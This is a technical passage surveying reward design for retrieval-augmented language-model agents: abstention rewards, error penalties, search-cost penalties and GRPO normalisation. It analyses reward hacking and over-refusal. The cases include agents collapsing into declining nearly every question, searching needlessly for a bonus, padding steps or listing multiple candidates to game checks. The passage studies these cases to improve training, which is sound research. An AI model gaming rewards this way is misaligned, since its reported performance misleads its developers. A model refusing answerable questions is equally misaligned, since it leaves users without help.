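The reward, however, does not penalise effort or wrong answers. Declining to answer earns 0 and answering earns 0 or more, so answering has a higher expected reward whenever the answer has some chance of sharing a word with the reference. An agent that maximised this reward would answer every question it had any chance on, so the collapse is a failure of optimisation.

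Giving failed answers and silence the same reward of zero may still have contributed. On a question that the agent nearly always gets wrong, silence loses almost no expected reward, so once the agent stops answering, there is hardly any gradient to make it start again. In PPO, a failed answer also has the same advantage as silence. If the critic predicts 0.4 and the update uses the final reward minus that prediction, both have an advantage of −0.4. Making the failed answer less likely then leaves more probability for everything else, including silence.

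But exact match also gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, and training with it was stable under the same prompt. Training collapsed with a prompt that asks for written reasoning, as the number of reasoning tags grew out of control. In one example, the agent retrieved a page that dates the first *Curious George* book to 1941, then kept repeating "1941" in its reasoning without submitting it as an answer. This looks more like losing the required format than avoiding the risk of a wrong answer.

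The repaired reward subtracts 0.1 if the agent never searches and 0.1 if it gives no answer:

$$R_{F1+} = F_1 - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no answer}].$$

The penalty for not answering means that even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores 0.1 more than no answer, so there is always a gradient towards answering. The penalty hardly changes the optimum, because answering was already at least as good as not answering.

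The penalty for not searching does change it. If an agent already knows an answer and a search would not improve it, the agent still gains 0.1 by searching, so the reward encourages over-searching on easy questions. Xu and colleagues tested the two penalties only together, so it is unclear whether this one was needed to stop a collapse that consisted of missing answers.

The repaired reward's gain over exact match depends on the optimiser. With PPO, the repaired reward raised average exact match by 0.007 on the larger model and 0.024 on the smaller one. With REINFORCE, the gains were about 0.017 and 0.003. These differences are small given that the runs were not repeated, so the evidence that repaired F1 is better than exact match is weaker than the evidence that the penalties prevent the collapse.

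### When declining is the better choice

A designer may want the agent to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Training for correctness alone tends to make it decline less often. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let a 7-billion-parameter model reply "I don't know" to any of 80 multi-hop questions. Before reinforcement learning, it declined 18.75 per cent of them. After training only for correctness, it declined 3.65 per cent, although its accuracy had risen only from 41.25 to 51.25 per cent.

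*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) hid every passage that contained the answer and measured how often agents declined to answer. Exact-match training reduced this rate from 47 per cent to between 3 and 14 per cent within 100 steps in three runs. The original rate did not reflect good judgement, however, because all the models tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

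In these cases, training moved the agents towards the behaviour that maximises the reward. Declining to answer again scored the same as answering wrongly, but this time the agents learned to answer almost everything. The reward is misspecified if the designer prefers no answer to a wrong one.

The usual remedy is to penalise errors. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one $-c$ and declining 0. If the agent is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

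$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c,$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The agent should therefore answer only above a confidence of 0.5 if $c = 1$, and only above 0.9 if $c = 9$.

In the running example with $c = 1$, answering from memory earns −0.28 on average, answering after one search 0.08, and answering after two 0.62. If $c = 4.5$, the threshold is about 0.82. Even after two searches the agent is right 81 per cent of the time, so if it knows only this average, it should decline every question.

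An agent that can tell whether its searches succeeded does much better. If the retriever finds each passage with probability 0.75, it finds both for 56 per cent of questions, and the answer is then always right. The answer is right with probability 0.6 if one passage is missing and 0.36 if both are. Answering only when both passages are present earns an average reward of 0.56, compared with −0.045 for always answering. A penalty for errors is useful only if the agent can tell which of its answers are more reliable.

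Some designers give 0 for a wrong answer and a reward $r$ for declining. This is the same scheme on a different scale. Adding $c$ to all three rewards and dividing by $1+c$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $c/(1+c)$ for declining, so $r$ equals the confidence threshold.

### How a penalty can lead to refusing everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that a model trained by policy gradients may not learn this threshold rule. In their analysis, the model answers a question with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number it computes from the question and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training changes $v$ in proportion to

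$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\bigl[(1+c)\,p - c - \beta\,(v - v_0)\bigr].$$

The first two terms in the square brackets are the expected reward for answering. The last is the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model, which had the value $v_0$. This penalty is meant to pull the model back if it starts to refuse too much.

The gradients of the reward and the KL penalty with respect to $v$ both contain the factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, where $\sigma(v)$ is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the probability is one half, but only about 0.001 when the probability is 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, both gradients are therefore too small to do much to make it start again.

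For this to silence questions that the model can answer, three conditions must hold:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer from a limited signal that all questions share, so training on hard questions also affects easy ones.
- Declining is an action that the model can take during training.

If each question had its own independent value of $v$, the policy would settle close to the threshold rule.

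One of the simulations has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.2. With $c = 4.5$, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The model can barely tell them apart at first, so the larger losses make it answer both kinds less often. As it stops answering, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on the training curve. With $c = 1$, answering everything earns 0.1 on average, and the model does not collapse into declining every question.

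Che and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on short factual questions. On 500 held-out questions that it usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the model to decline to answer the easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

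Their proposed repair removes declining from training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence $h$ between 0 and 1. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - h)^2.$$

The part after $\alpha Y$ is the Brier score, which is highest on average when $h$ equals the true probability of being right. The designer applies the threshold $c/(1+c)$ only when the model is in use.

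The weight $\alpha$ must be greater than 1. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 40 per cent of the time and reports 0.4 earns 0.76 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 earns 1. The model could therefore increase its reward by becoming less accurate. With $\alpha = 2$, the first model averages 1.56 and the second still averages 1.

After this training, the small model's confidence exceeded the threshold on about 80 per cent of questions, up from 47 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. The larger model's confidence exceeded the threshold on 98 per cent of questions, and its accuracy reached 0.94. Che and colleagues calculated confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

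These experiments involved no searching, and Che and colleagues chose training questions on which answering everything loses points. Search agents could easily be in the same position. An agent that answers every question and is right 43 per cent of the time, like the best 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, loses 0.14 per question on average if $c = 1$. Retrieved passages may, however, make it easier to tell which questions the agent can answer.

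Some studies report no such collapse. *TruthRL* (2025) used $c = 1$ and found that this simple scheme generally worked better than binary rewards or more complicated designs. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the credit for declining according to the other trajectories in the GRPO group. Their method beat the fixed scheme on 17 of 31 datasets without losing accuracy. Che and colleagues suggest that a model that answered every question may not have lost points on the training data in these two studies.

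### Search agents that earn a reward for declining

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, began with a fixed reward $r$ for declining. With $r = 0.05$, a 7-billion-parameter model with no earlier training in search declined 99.9 per cent of questions. They call this reward hacking, but the reward strongly favours answering. Declining everything earns 0.05 per question, while the same model trained with $r = 0$ was right 49 per cent of the time. Training therefore failed to reach the policy that the reward favours.

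GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes, because it makes a tiny reward for declining count as much as a large one in groups without a right answer. Once every trajectory in a group declines, the rewards give no training signal.

Imitating 5,000 successful runs from a stronger model before reinforcement learning prevented this collapse. The proposed method, AWA-RL, also sets a different reward for each question. An earlier version of the agent attempts the question several times to estimate its success rate $p$, and the reward for declining is

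$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.2$, declining earns 0.45 when $p$ is 0.05 but only 0.02 when $p$ is 0.9. By this formula, declining is the better choice below a success rate of about 0.25. A further adjustment raises or lowers $r$ during training to keep the overall share of refusals near its expected level.

BAPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives 0.5 for "I don't know" only if none of the eight trajectories for that question is right. This condition doesn't protect questions the agent can answer if the agent always declines, because it then never produces a right answer and always receives the 0.5. Even if it could answer a question correctly 40 per cent of the time, it would receive more on average by declining than by trying.

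This reward depends on the other trajectories in the group, so it is not the function of one run's states and actions that an MDP requires. If the other seven trajectories all attempt an answer, declining is better only when the success rate is below about 0.15, but if they all decline, the threshold rises to 0.5. For questions with success rates between these thresholds, the result of training can depend on how often the agent declines at the start.

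BAPO therefore withholds the reward for declining until accuracy stops improving, unless refusals become very rare. After that, it still withholds the reward on questions where the agent's answers vary widely. When Liu and colleagues removed both safeguards from a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of refusals rose from 16.8 to 35.2 per cent and accuracy fell from 44.8 to 37.8 per cent.

The next table gives the results of both studies as percentages of all questions. Both used a language model to judge the answers, but their question sets and training differ, so only rows from the same study are comparable. Some figures are recalculated from published accuracy and precision.

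| Study and model | Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA-RL study, 7B after imitation | None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| | Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| | Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 |
| | AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| BAPO study, 7B | None | 51.7 | 48.3 | 0 |
| | BAPO | 50.5 | 35.9 | 13.6 |
| BAPO study, 3B | None | 45.1 | 54.9 | 0 |
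| | Fixed, 0.5 | 30.6 | 16.3 | 53.1 |
| | BAPO | 44.8 | 38.4 | 16.8 |

AWA-RL with $\gamma = 0.2$ removed about 16 wrong answers and two right ones per hundred questions. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, precision (the share of given answers that are right) rose from 0.559 to 0.662 and accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529. BAPO's results on the 7-billion-parameter model are similar, with 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and one fewer right answer. Its refusals were also fairly well chosen, since a model trained only for correctness failed all five attempts on 76.7 per cent of the questions BAPO declined.

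Whether these methods are better than a fixed reward depends on how harmful an error is. The agent that declined 53.1 per cent of questions did what it was rewarded for, though Liu and colleagues describe it as another case of reward hacking. With a fixed reward of 0.5 for declining, an agent earns more by declining whenever its chance of answering correctly is below 0.5. Under that reward, this agent earned 0.57 per question, compared with 0.53 for BAPO and 0.45 for the agent that never declined. If the designer considers 53.1 per cent too many refusals, the reward for declining was too high.

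In the AWA-RL study, however, training with a fixed reward of 0.2 for declining missed the optimum. The resulting agent earned 0.536 per question under that reward, less than the 0.554 earned by the agent trained with no reward for declining. AWA-RL with $\gamma = 0.2$ made about as many errors as the agent trained with the fixed reward of 0.2 and gave four more right answers per hundred questions. Its advantage almost disappears when errors are penalized heavily. At $c = 1$, the best fixed reward scores 0.297 and the best version of AWA-RL, with $\gamma = 1$, scores 0.299.

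Yang and colleagues found that the released AWA-RL agent never declined to answer, even when they had removed the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the developers' own tests, in which it declined to answer 19.2 per cent of ordinary questions. The released weights may come from a different training run, or the scoring program may have missed the agent's phrase for declining, "not enough information".

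In their own method, Yang and colleagues subtract 0.1 for a wrong answer and give the full reward of 1 for declining when the evidence is missing. Their 7-billion-parameter agent declined 37.6 per cent of questions without evidence, but also 27.8 per cent of questions whose evidence was available. Without the penalty, it declined 20.6 per cent of questions without evidence, and its precision on ordinary questions was 42.3 instead of 47.1 per cent. The penalty made the agent more cautious, but the agent still could not reliably tell when the evidence was missing, since its rate of declining was only about ten points higher in those cases.

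This reward also treats a correct answer from memory as an error if the supporting passage is missing. That suits a designer who wants every answer to rest on a document, but not one who cares only about accuracy.

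## Cost penalties: when making search expensive changes the answer

If the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent that searches ten times for an easy fact earns as much as one that searches once. Designers who pay for searches, or whose users have to wait for them, often subtract a cost:

$$R = \text{correctness} - \lambda \times \text{number of searches}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a price in accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the designer would give up ten percentage points of accuracy to save one search per question. The running example gives these expected rewards:

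| Searches | Accuracy | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Two searches are better than none when $0.81 - 2\lambda > 0.36$, or $\lambda < 0.225$. Above that value, the best policy is not to search. One search is never best, because $\lambda$ would have to be below 0.18 for it to beat none and above 0.27 for it to beat two. A designer who raises $\lambda$ from 0.22 to 0.23, hoping for slightly fewer searches, therefore changes the optimum from two searches to none and lowers the accuracy from 0.81 to 0.36.

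The jump occurs because the second search raises accuracy more than the first. If a question needs $n$ facts, each search multiplies the chance of a right answer by 1.5, so the best policy is to look up all the facts or none. The agent stops searching when the penalty per search exceeds $(0.9^n - 0.6^n)/n$, which is 0.30 for one fact, 0.225 for two and 0.171 for three. As a uniform penalty rises, the agent therefore stops searching first on the questions that need the most facts. At $\lambda = 0.2$, it still searches on questions that need one or two facts, but it answers three-fact questions from memory and gets 22 per cent of them right instead of 73.

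If the agent can see whether a search succeeded, its best policy on the two-fact question for $\lambda$ between 0.18 and about 0.23 is to search once and continue only if it found the passage. This policy has an accuracy of 0.765. At higher $\lambda$, accuracy still drops to 0.36.

If the resources a search uses are really worth a quarter as much as a right answer, then never searching is the correct policy and the reward is sound. The reward is misspecified if the designer chose $\lambda$ only to discourage searching mildly.

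### Early prices for retrieval

*SmartRAG* (2024) used a reward of this kind, deducting a constant for each retrieval and training with PPO. Earlier that year, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing RAG for Domain Chatbots* (Kulkarni, Tangarajan and colleagues, 2024) had discouraged retrieval less directly. Its chatbot answered questions about a credit card from a list of 72 frequently asked questions. A small separate model decided for each message whether to fetch entries from the list. Fetching earned 0.1 whatever the quality of the answer. Skipping earned 2 if GPT-4 rated the answer good and −1 if GPT-4 rated it bad.

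Kulkarni and colleagues wanted the model to fetch unless it was highly confident that it could do without. But if skipping gives a good answer with probability $p$, it pays whenever

$$2p - (1-p) > 0.1,$$

which is true for any $p$ above about 0.37 (ignoring the small effect on later messages). For a threshold of 0.9, a bad answer would have had to cost 17 instead of 1.

The low threshold did no visible harm. On a test conversation of 91 messages, tokens sent to the language model fell by 31 per cent, and accuracy rose from 0.989 to 1, a difference of one message. About two fifths of the saving came from a separate rule that returned a stored answer when a message closely matched a listed question. When Kulkarni and colleagues reduced the reward for a good skip to the same size as the penalty, which puts the threshold at 0.55, the saving was still about 30 per cent. Few messages probably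 fell between the two thresholds, because most were clear-cut. A greeting needs no retrieval, and a first question about the card's fees can hardly be answered without it.

### DeepRAG's reward and its training labels

Guan and colleagues multiply correctness and cost instead of subtracting one from the other. DeepRAG, whose agent chooses between retrieval and memory at each sub-question, has the reward

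$$R = -C \times T,$$

where $T$ is the total retrieval cost and $C$ is 1 for a correct final answer and infinite for a wrong one. If each retrieval costs 1, correct answers earn 0, −1 or −2 after zero, one or two retrievals, so the reward ranks them by cost as intended.

A wrong answer after any retrieval earns minus infinity, so every policy that sometimes errs after retrieving has an expected reward of minus infinity. In the running example, this is true of both the one-search and the two-search policies, so the reward can't be used to choose between them. For a wrong answer from memory, the formula gives infinity times zero, which is undefined. If the product is set to 0, a wrong guess earns more than a right answer that took one search, and the best policy is never to search. If it is set to minus infinity, all three policies in the example are equally bad.

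DeepRAG's training never uses this expectation. Its tree search evaluates individual paths and keeps the correct path with the fewest retrievals, or nothing if no path is correct.

An ordinary penalty can rank finished paths in the same way, provided the total deduction stays below 1. With at most two retrievals and $\lambda = 0.3$, a right answer after two searches earns 0.4 and a wrong answer after none earns 0. But 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.225, so an agent trained to maximise the average reward should never search. A reward can rank every pair of outcomes correctly and still favour the wrong policy, because a policy's average reward also depends on how likely each outcome is.

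The tree search has a different weakness because it does not distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge. For the film question, it first tries the path that answers both sub-questions from memory. With probability 0.36 both answers are right, and the path becomes a training example in which neither sub-question needs a search. The program compares only the final answer with the reference. If the model names the wrong director but that person comes from the same town as the right one, the path also passes, and the imitation stage teaches the false intermediate answer. The later preference stage takes its labels from a path chosen in the same way.

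The harm from this depends on how much of the model's success is luck. Suppose a question needs one fact, and attempts from memory and from retrieval succeed independently with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. The label is then "memory" for 60 per cent of questions and "retrieve" for 36 per cent, and the other 4 per cent get no label. A model that cannot tell these questions apart learns that memory is usually preferred. If it therefore always answers from memory, its accuracy is 0.6 instead of 0.9. Under an ordinary penalty, always using memory would be right only if $\lambda$ exceeded 0.3. But if the model reliably knows 60 per cent of the facts and never guesses the rest, the labels are correct.

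There is evidence that DeepRAG's labels contain information about the model's knowledge. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Guan and colleagues measured how well each method's retrieval decisions matched that knowledge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepRAG scored 0.451 and the best competing method scored 0.341. On WebQuestions, the preference stage reduced the average number of retrievals from 0.43 to 0.28, while exact match rose from 30.0 to 32.7 per cent.

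The rule did less well on a set of time-sensitive questions, where memory goes out of date. The model that imitated the paths with the fewest retrievals scored 50.5 per cent, slightly below models that imitated random paths (51.4) or the paths with the most retrievals (51.1). Guan and colleagues also tried preferences between sentences, ranked by retrieval efficiency. The average score over all sets fell from 46.6 to 21.1 because the model relied far too much on memory.

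### How GRPO cancels the price

So far, $\lambda$ has been a number that the designer controls. In GRPO, it can lose its effect. Suppose a group contains four correct trajectories with one to four searches:

| Searches | Reward, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Reward, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.8 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.7 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.6 | −1.34 |

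Subtracting the mean removes the reward for correctness, which all four share. What remains is proportional to $\lambda$, but so is the standard deviation, and the two cancel:

$$A_i = \frac{(1 - \lambda n_i) - (1 - \lambda \bar n)}{\lambda\,\sigma_n} = \frac{\bar n - n_i}{\sigma_n},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of searches in trajectory $i$, and $\bar n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. *APR* (2026), a paper on shortening written reasoning, derives the same result for a length penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, all four advantages are zero. With any positive $\lambda$ that is large compared with the stabilising constant in the denominator, they have the full size shown in the table.

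This can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose a question needs one fact, each search carries a penalty of 0.001, and each group has two trajectories, one that searches and one that relies on memory. The expected reward is 0.899 for searching and 0.6 for memory. But in a group of two, the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however small the difference. Searching gets the higher reward only if its answer is right and the answer from memory is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. In the other 64 per cent of groups, memory gets the higher reward, usually because both answers are right and memory avoids the penalty. The agent therefore learns to stop searching, even though searching has a much higher expected reward.

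Larger groups weaken the effect because they more often contain both right and wrong answers, but they do not remove it. If seven of eight trajectories search and one relies on memory, the last still has an average advantage of about +0.06, so training moves the agent some way from always searching. The effect also grows as the agent improves, because more groups contain only right answers. For groups of eight, the share is about 19 per cent when each answer is right with probability 0.81, and 43 per cent when the probability is 0.9.

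In mixed groups $\lambda$ does matter, and the danger is setting it too high. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six responses, three of them correct. A length penalty reduces the correct responses' rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the third falls from 1 to −0.17, so training makes that correct response less likely. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where nearly every response is correct. It suggests choosing the penalty so that a correct response of average length never gets a negative advantage, and notes that this can still fail when the whole group is correct.

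Trainers can leave out the division by the standard deviation. The four trajectories in the table then get advantages within ±0.015 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and within ±0.15 at $\lambda = 0.1$, so the penalty's weight matters again. Trainers can also discard groups in which every answer is right, as the GRPO variant DAPO does, but those are the groups where cutting searches is least likely to reduce accuracy. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them. If the penalty then has a weight of 0.2, the advantages in the table shrink to about ±0.27 and ±0.09. This method preserves the weight but loses the penalty's original scale, so a difference of one token within a group can count as much as a difference of a thousand.

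### Memory and latency in Dynamic Search-R1

Hashemi, Rühle and Rajmohan (2025) compared two definitions of cost in *Cost-Aware Retrieval-Augmentation Reasoning Models with Adaptive Retrieval Depth*. Their agent, Dynamic Search-R1, extends Search-R1. A search returns only the top document, and the agent can then request any number of further documents from the same ranked list.

The first penalty counts all tokens, whether the agent wrote them or the search engine returned them, because both take up memory. The second estimates latency. On the hardware that Hashemi and colleagues used, writing a token took 0.41 milliseconds and reading one took 0.057, so a written token counts about seven times as much. Under the latency penalty, an agent does better to read another document than to write a long argument about the ones it has.

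For GRPO, they normalise reward and cost separately, as in *GDPO*, and subtract the normalised cost with a weight $\alpha$. For PPO, the final reward is

$$\max\{\epsilon r,\; r - \alpha c\},$$

where $r$ is exact match, $c$ is the cost and $\epsilon = 0.2$. A right answer therefore earns at least 0.2, and a wrong answer earns 0 however much it cost. The formula must use a rescaled cost. If $c$ were the raw number of tokens and $\alpha$ were 0.2, as in the main experiments, a run of 1,000 tokens would incur a deduction of 200. Every right answer would earn the minimum, and cost would make no difference.

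The floor ensures that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one however heavily its searches are penalised, but searching can still have a lower expected reward than answering from memory. If the penalty for two searches reduces the reward for a right answer to 0.2, the two-search policy in the running example has an expected reward of 0.81 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16, compared with 0.36 for answering from memory.

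The table gives averages over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, calculated from the scores for each set.

| Agent | Exact match | Tokens | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.370 | 1,237 | 96 |
| Dynamic Search-R1, no cost | 0.395 | 1,506 | 109 |
| With memory cost | 0.390 | 1,063 | 91 |
| With latency cost | 0.391 | 1,086 | 80 |

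Compared with the same agent trained without a penalty, the latency penalty reduced latency by 26 per cent and exact match by only 0.4 points. The agent without a penalty scored highest, so the gain in accuracy over Search-R1 came from the ability to ask for more documents. Each penalty also reduced what it measured. The memory version used the fewest tokens, while the latency version was faster because it wrote less. On Natural Questions, the published speeds and totals imply that the latency version wrote about 40 tokens per question and the memory version about 80, ignoring search engine time.

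These results come from a moderate penalty. Hashemi and colleagues increased $\alpha$ until exact match on a validation set became significantly worse than with no penalty, and kept the highest value before that point. At larger values, accuracy dropped substantially.

### Charging only correct answers

The basic penalty applies to every search, whether or not the final answer is correct. If all eight trajectories for a hard question fail, their rewards differ only in the penalty, and GRPO raises the probability of the trajectory with the fewest searches. The agent therefore learns to stop searching sooner on questions it cannot yet answer. A common remedy is to deduct the penalty only from correct answers, as Hashemi and colleagues' PPO reward does. A group with no correct answers then provides no training signal.

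Penalizing searches only when the answer is correct also changes the optimum. In the running example, the expected rewards become 0.36, $0.54(1-\lambda)$ and $0.81(1-2\lambda)$. Two searches are best below $\lambda = 0.25$, one between 0.25 and 0.33, and none above that. The decline is more gradual than before, but a large enough penalty still eliminates search. And because searches that end in a wrong answer carry no penalty, the agent has no incentive to stop before the action limit when its collection seems to lack the answer.

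*ProMMSearchAgent* tested a correct-only penalty from earlier work, which multiplies the outcome reward by 0.9 if the agent uses any tool. It reports that such a penalty can produce a "tool-shy" policy that searches too little on questions that need outside knowledge. The policy that maximises this reward would be only mildly tool-shy, since skipping the search is optimal only if memory is at least 90 per cent as accurate as searching. A stronger aversion suggests a training failure, and GRPO's normalisation is one possible cause.

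Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined correct-only rewards most closely in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, but they studied the length of written reasoning in mathematics, without search. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters using GRPO with groups of 16. The reward for a correct answer was 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. In some runs, the reward for a wrong answer also included a length term, with weight $\beta$.

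| Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 5,553 |
| Correct-only, first run | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| Correct-only, second run | 59.6 | 591 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 65.8 | 901 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 61.8 | 991 |
| $\beta = 0.10$ | 66.2 | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed into short, poor reasoning, even at the smallest weight. Lee and colleagues conclude that correct-only rewards are necessary for stability but not sufficient, because one of the two correct-only runs also collapsed.

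The first half of that conclusion is less well supported than the second. Three collapses out of three against one out of two is a small difference, and the printed formula is a further reason for doubt. It subtracts $\beta(1 - \ell/L)$ from wrong answers, where $\ell$ is the length and $L$ the maximum, so it penalises short wrong answers most and would encourage long ones. The paper's explanation assumes the opposite. Either the formula contains a misprint or something else caused the collapse. A separate run with an unambiguous penalty on all long answers did collapse, reaching 68.0 per cent with 561 tokens, which fits the explanation. But GRPO-LEAD also collapsed, even though the paper's formula for it gives every wrong answer a flat −1.

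GRPO's normalisation can turn a trivial difference in length into an advantage of ordinary size, as in the search example above. That would explain why $\beta = 0.01$ did as much damage as $\beta = 0.10$, and why over-compression can start among the correct answers alone. Lee and colleagues also argue that advantages can grow without limit when lengths in a group become nearly equal, but with the standard deviation taken over the whole group, an advantage in a group of 16 cannot exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9.

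*SAAS* (2026) brings the correct-only idea back to search agents and adjusts the penalty to the question. It applies the penalty only when the answer matches the reference completely. If the question needs no search, it penalises every search by $\alpha$. If the question needs search, it penalises only searches beyond $N_{\min}$, the smallest number of searches in any correct trajectory of the group. This avoids penalising trajectories just because the question takes many searches to answer.

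However, a lucky guess can lower the minimum. Suppose three of eight trajectories answer a two-fact question from memory. At least one of them is right with probability $1 - 0.64^3 \approx 0.74$, and unless the method has some other check, one correct guess sets $N_{\min}$ to zero. Every search in the other trajectories then counts as redundant, which is the same error as in DeepRAG's labels.

### Judging each search

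A count of searches doesn't show which ones were useful. In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) check each step of a trajectory separately. To detect over-search, they have the same model answer the agent's search query without documents. If another language model judges that this answer agrees with what the agent concluded after searching, the search counts as unnecessary. To detect under-search, they have a language model check every step the agent took from memory, and a false or illogical step counts as a missed search.

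The agent then earns a bonus for the share of its steps that pass:

$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4\,A F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N},$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer, $F$ is 1 for the required format, and $N_{\text{good}}$ of the $N$ steps pass. A well-formed wrong answer earns 0.2 and a well-formed right one between 1 and 1.4.

Luck affects this check too, but the size of the bonus limits its effect. Suppose that, on a question with one fact, memory is right 60 per cent of the time and searching is right 90 per cent of the time. A correct search then counts as unnecessary 60 per cent of the time, but searching still earns an average reward of 1.06, compared with 0.92 for memory. Memory becomes the better choice only when it is right more than about 69 per cent of the time.

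The bonus is a share of steps, so one unnecessary search among two steps halves it, while one among ten reduces it by a tenth. An agent could therefore protect its bonus by adding easy, true steps from memory.

HiPRAG's headline result is a fall in the over-search rate from more than 27 per cent to 2.3 per cent, but the first figure comes from agents in earlier work. When Wu and colleagues added the bonus in the same set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, the rate fell from 5.2 to 2.3 per cent of searches. The under-search rate fell from 43.3 to 32.6 per cent of steps taken from memory, and accuracy rose from 61.2 to 67.2 per cent. An answer counts as accurate if the reference appears anywhere in it, so these accuracy figures are not comparable with exact match. The same measure serves as $A$ in the reward, so an agent can list several candidates without losing any reward.

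Tests with a 3-billion-parameter model and PPO separate the two checks. All figures are percentages.

| Steps that count towards the bonus | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Searches only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Steps from memory only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Discouraging unnecessary searches alone reduced over-search slightly, but it also made the agent rely on memory when it should have searched, and it did not improve accuracy. Most of the gain came from checking the steps that the agent answered from memory. A stronger model does this check, which serves more as an additional test of truth than as a way to limit searches.

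The drop in searches is also hard to attribute to the over-search check. With the same 3-billion-parameter model and PPO, Search-R1 averaged 2.45 searches and HiPRAG 1.75. If about 6 per cent of Search-R1's searches were unnecessary by HiPRAG's test, removing all of them would have lowered its average only to 2.3. Most of the eliminated searches must have been of another kind, such as repeated or failed queries about facts the model did not know.

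### Setting a budget instead of a price

A designer often knows how many searches the service can support but not how large a gain in accuracy would justify an extra search. It is then natural to maximise accuracy while keeping the average number of searches at or below a budget $b$. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP.

With a budget of one search per question, the obvious policy is to search exactly once, which gives an accuracy of 0.54. It is better to search twice on a random half of the questions and not at all on the other half:

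$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.36 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.81 = 0.585.$$

No fixed penalty makes this mixture the unique optimum. When $\lambda$ is below 0.225, the agent should always search twice, and when it is above 0.225, the agent should never search. At 0.225, both policies and every mixture of them have the same expected reward. The mixture is allowed only if the constraint applies to the average over questions. A hard limit of one search per question, like the action limits in Search-R1 and Dynamic Search-R1, rules out the mixture and leaves 0.54 as the best possible accuracy.

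In practice, a trainer can enforce an average budget by adjusting the price during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar n - b)\},$$

where $\bar n$ is the recent average number of searches and $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls when it has searches to spare. In the running example, it would hover around 0.225, and the agent might swing between searching twice and not searching, so a copy saved at one moment could be far from the budget. The adjustment also requires an update in which the price has an effect. With ordinary GRPO, changing $\lambda$ does nothing in groups where every answer is right.

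Lee and colleagues use a similar controller with the roles reversed, holding accuracy steady while reducing length. Their method, ACOER, raises the weight of the brevity bonus by 2 per cent at a time and cuts it by 5 per cent whenever recent accuracy has dropped by two points or more. It measures brevity against the recent average length of correct answers. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4 per cent on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62 per cent fewer than at the start, but accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. A constraint on average accuracy allows such a loss, as does a fixed penalty, so a designer who cares about hard questions has to set a separate limit for them.

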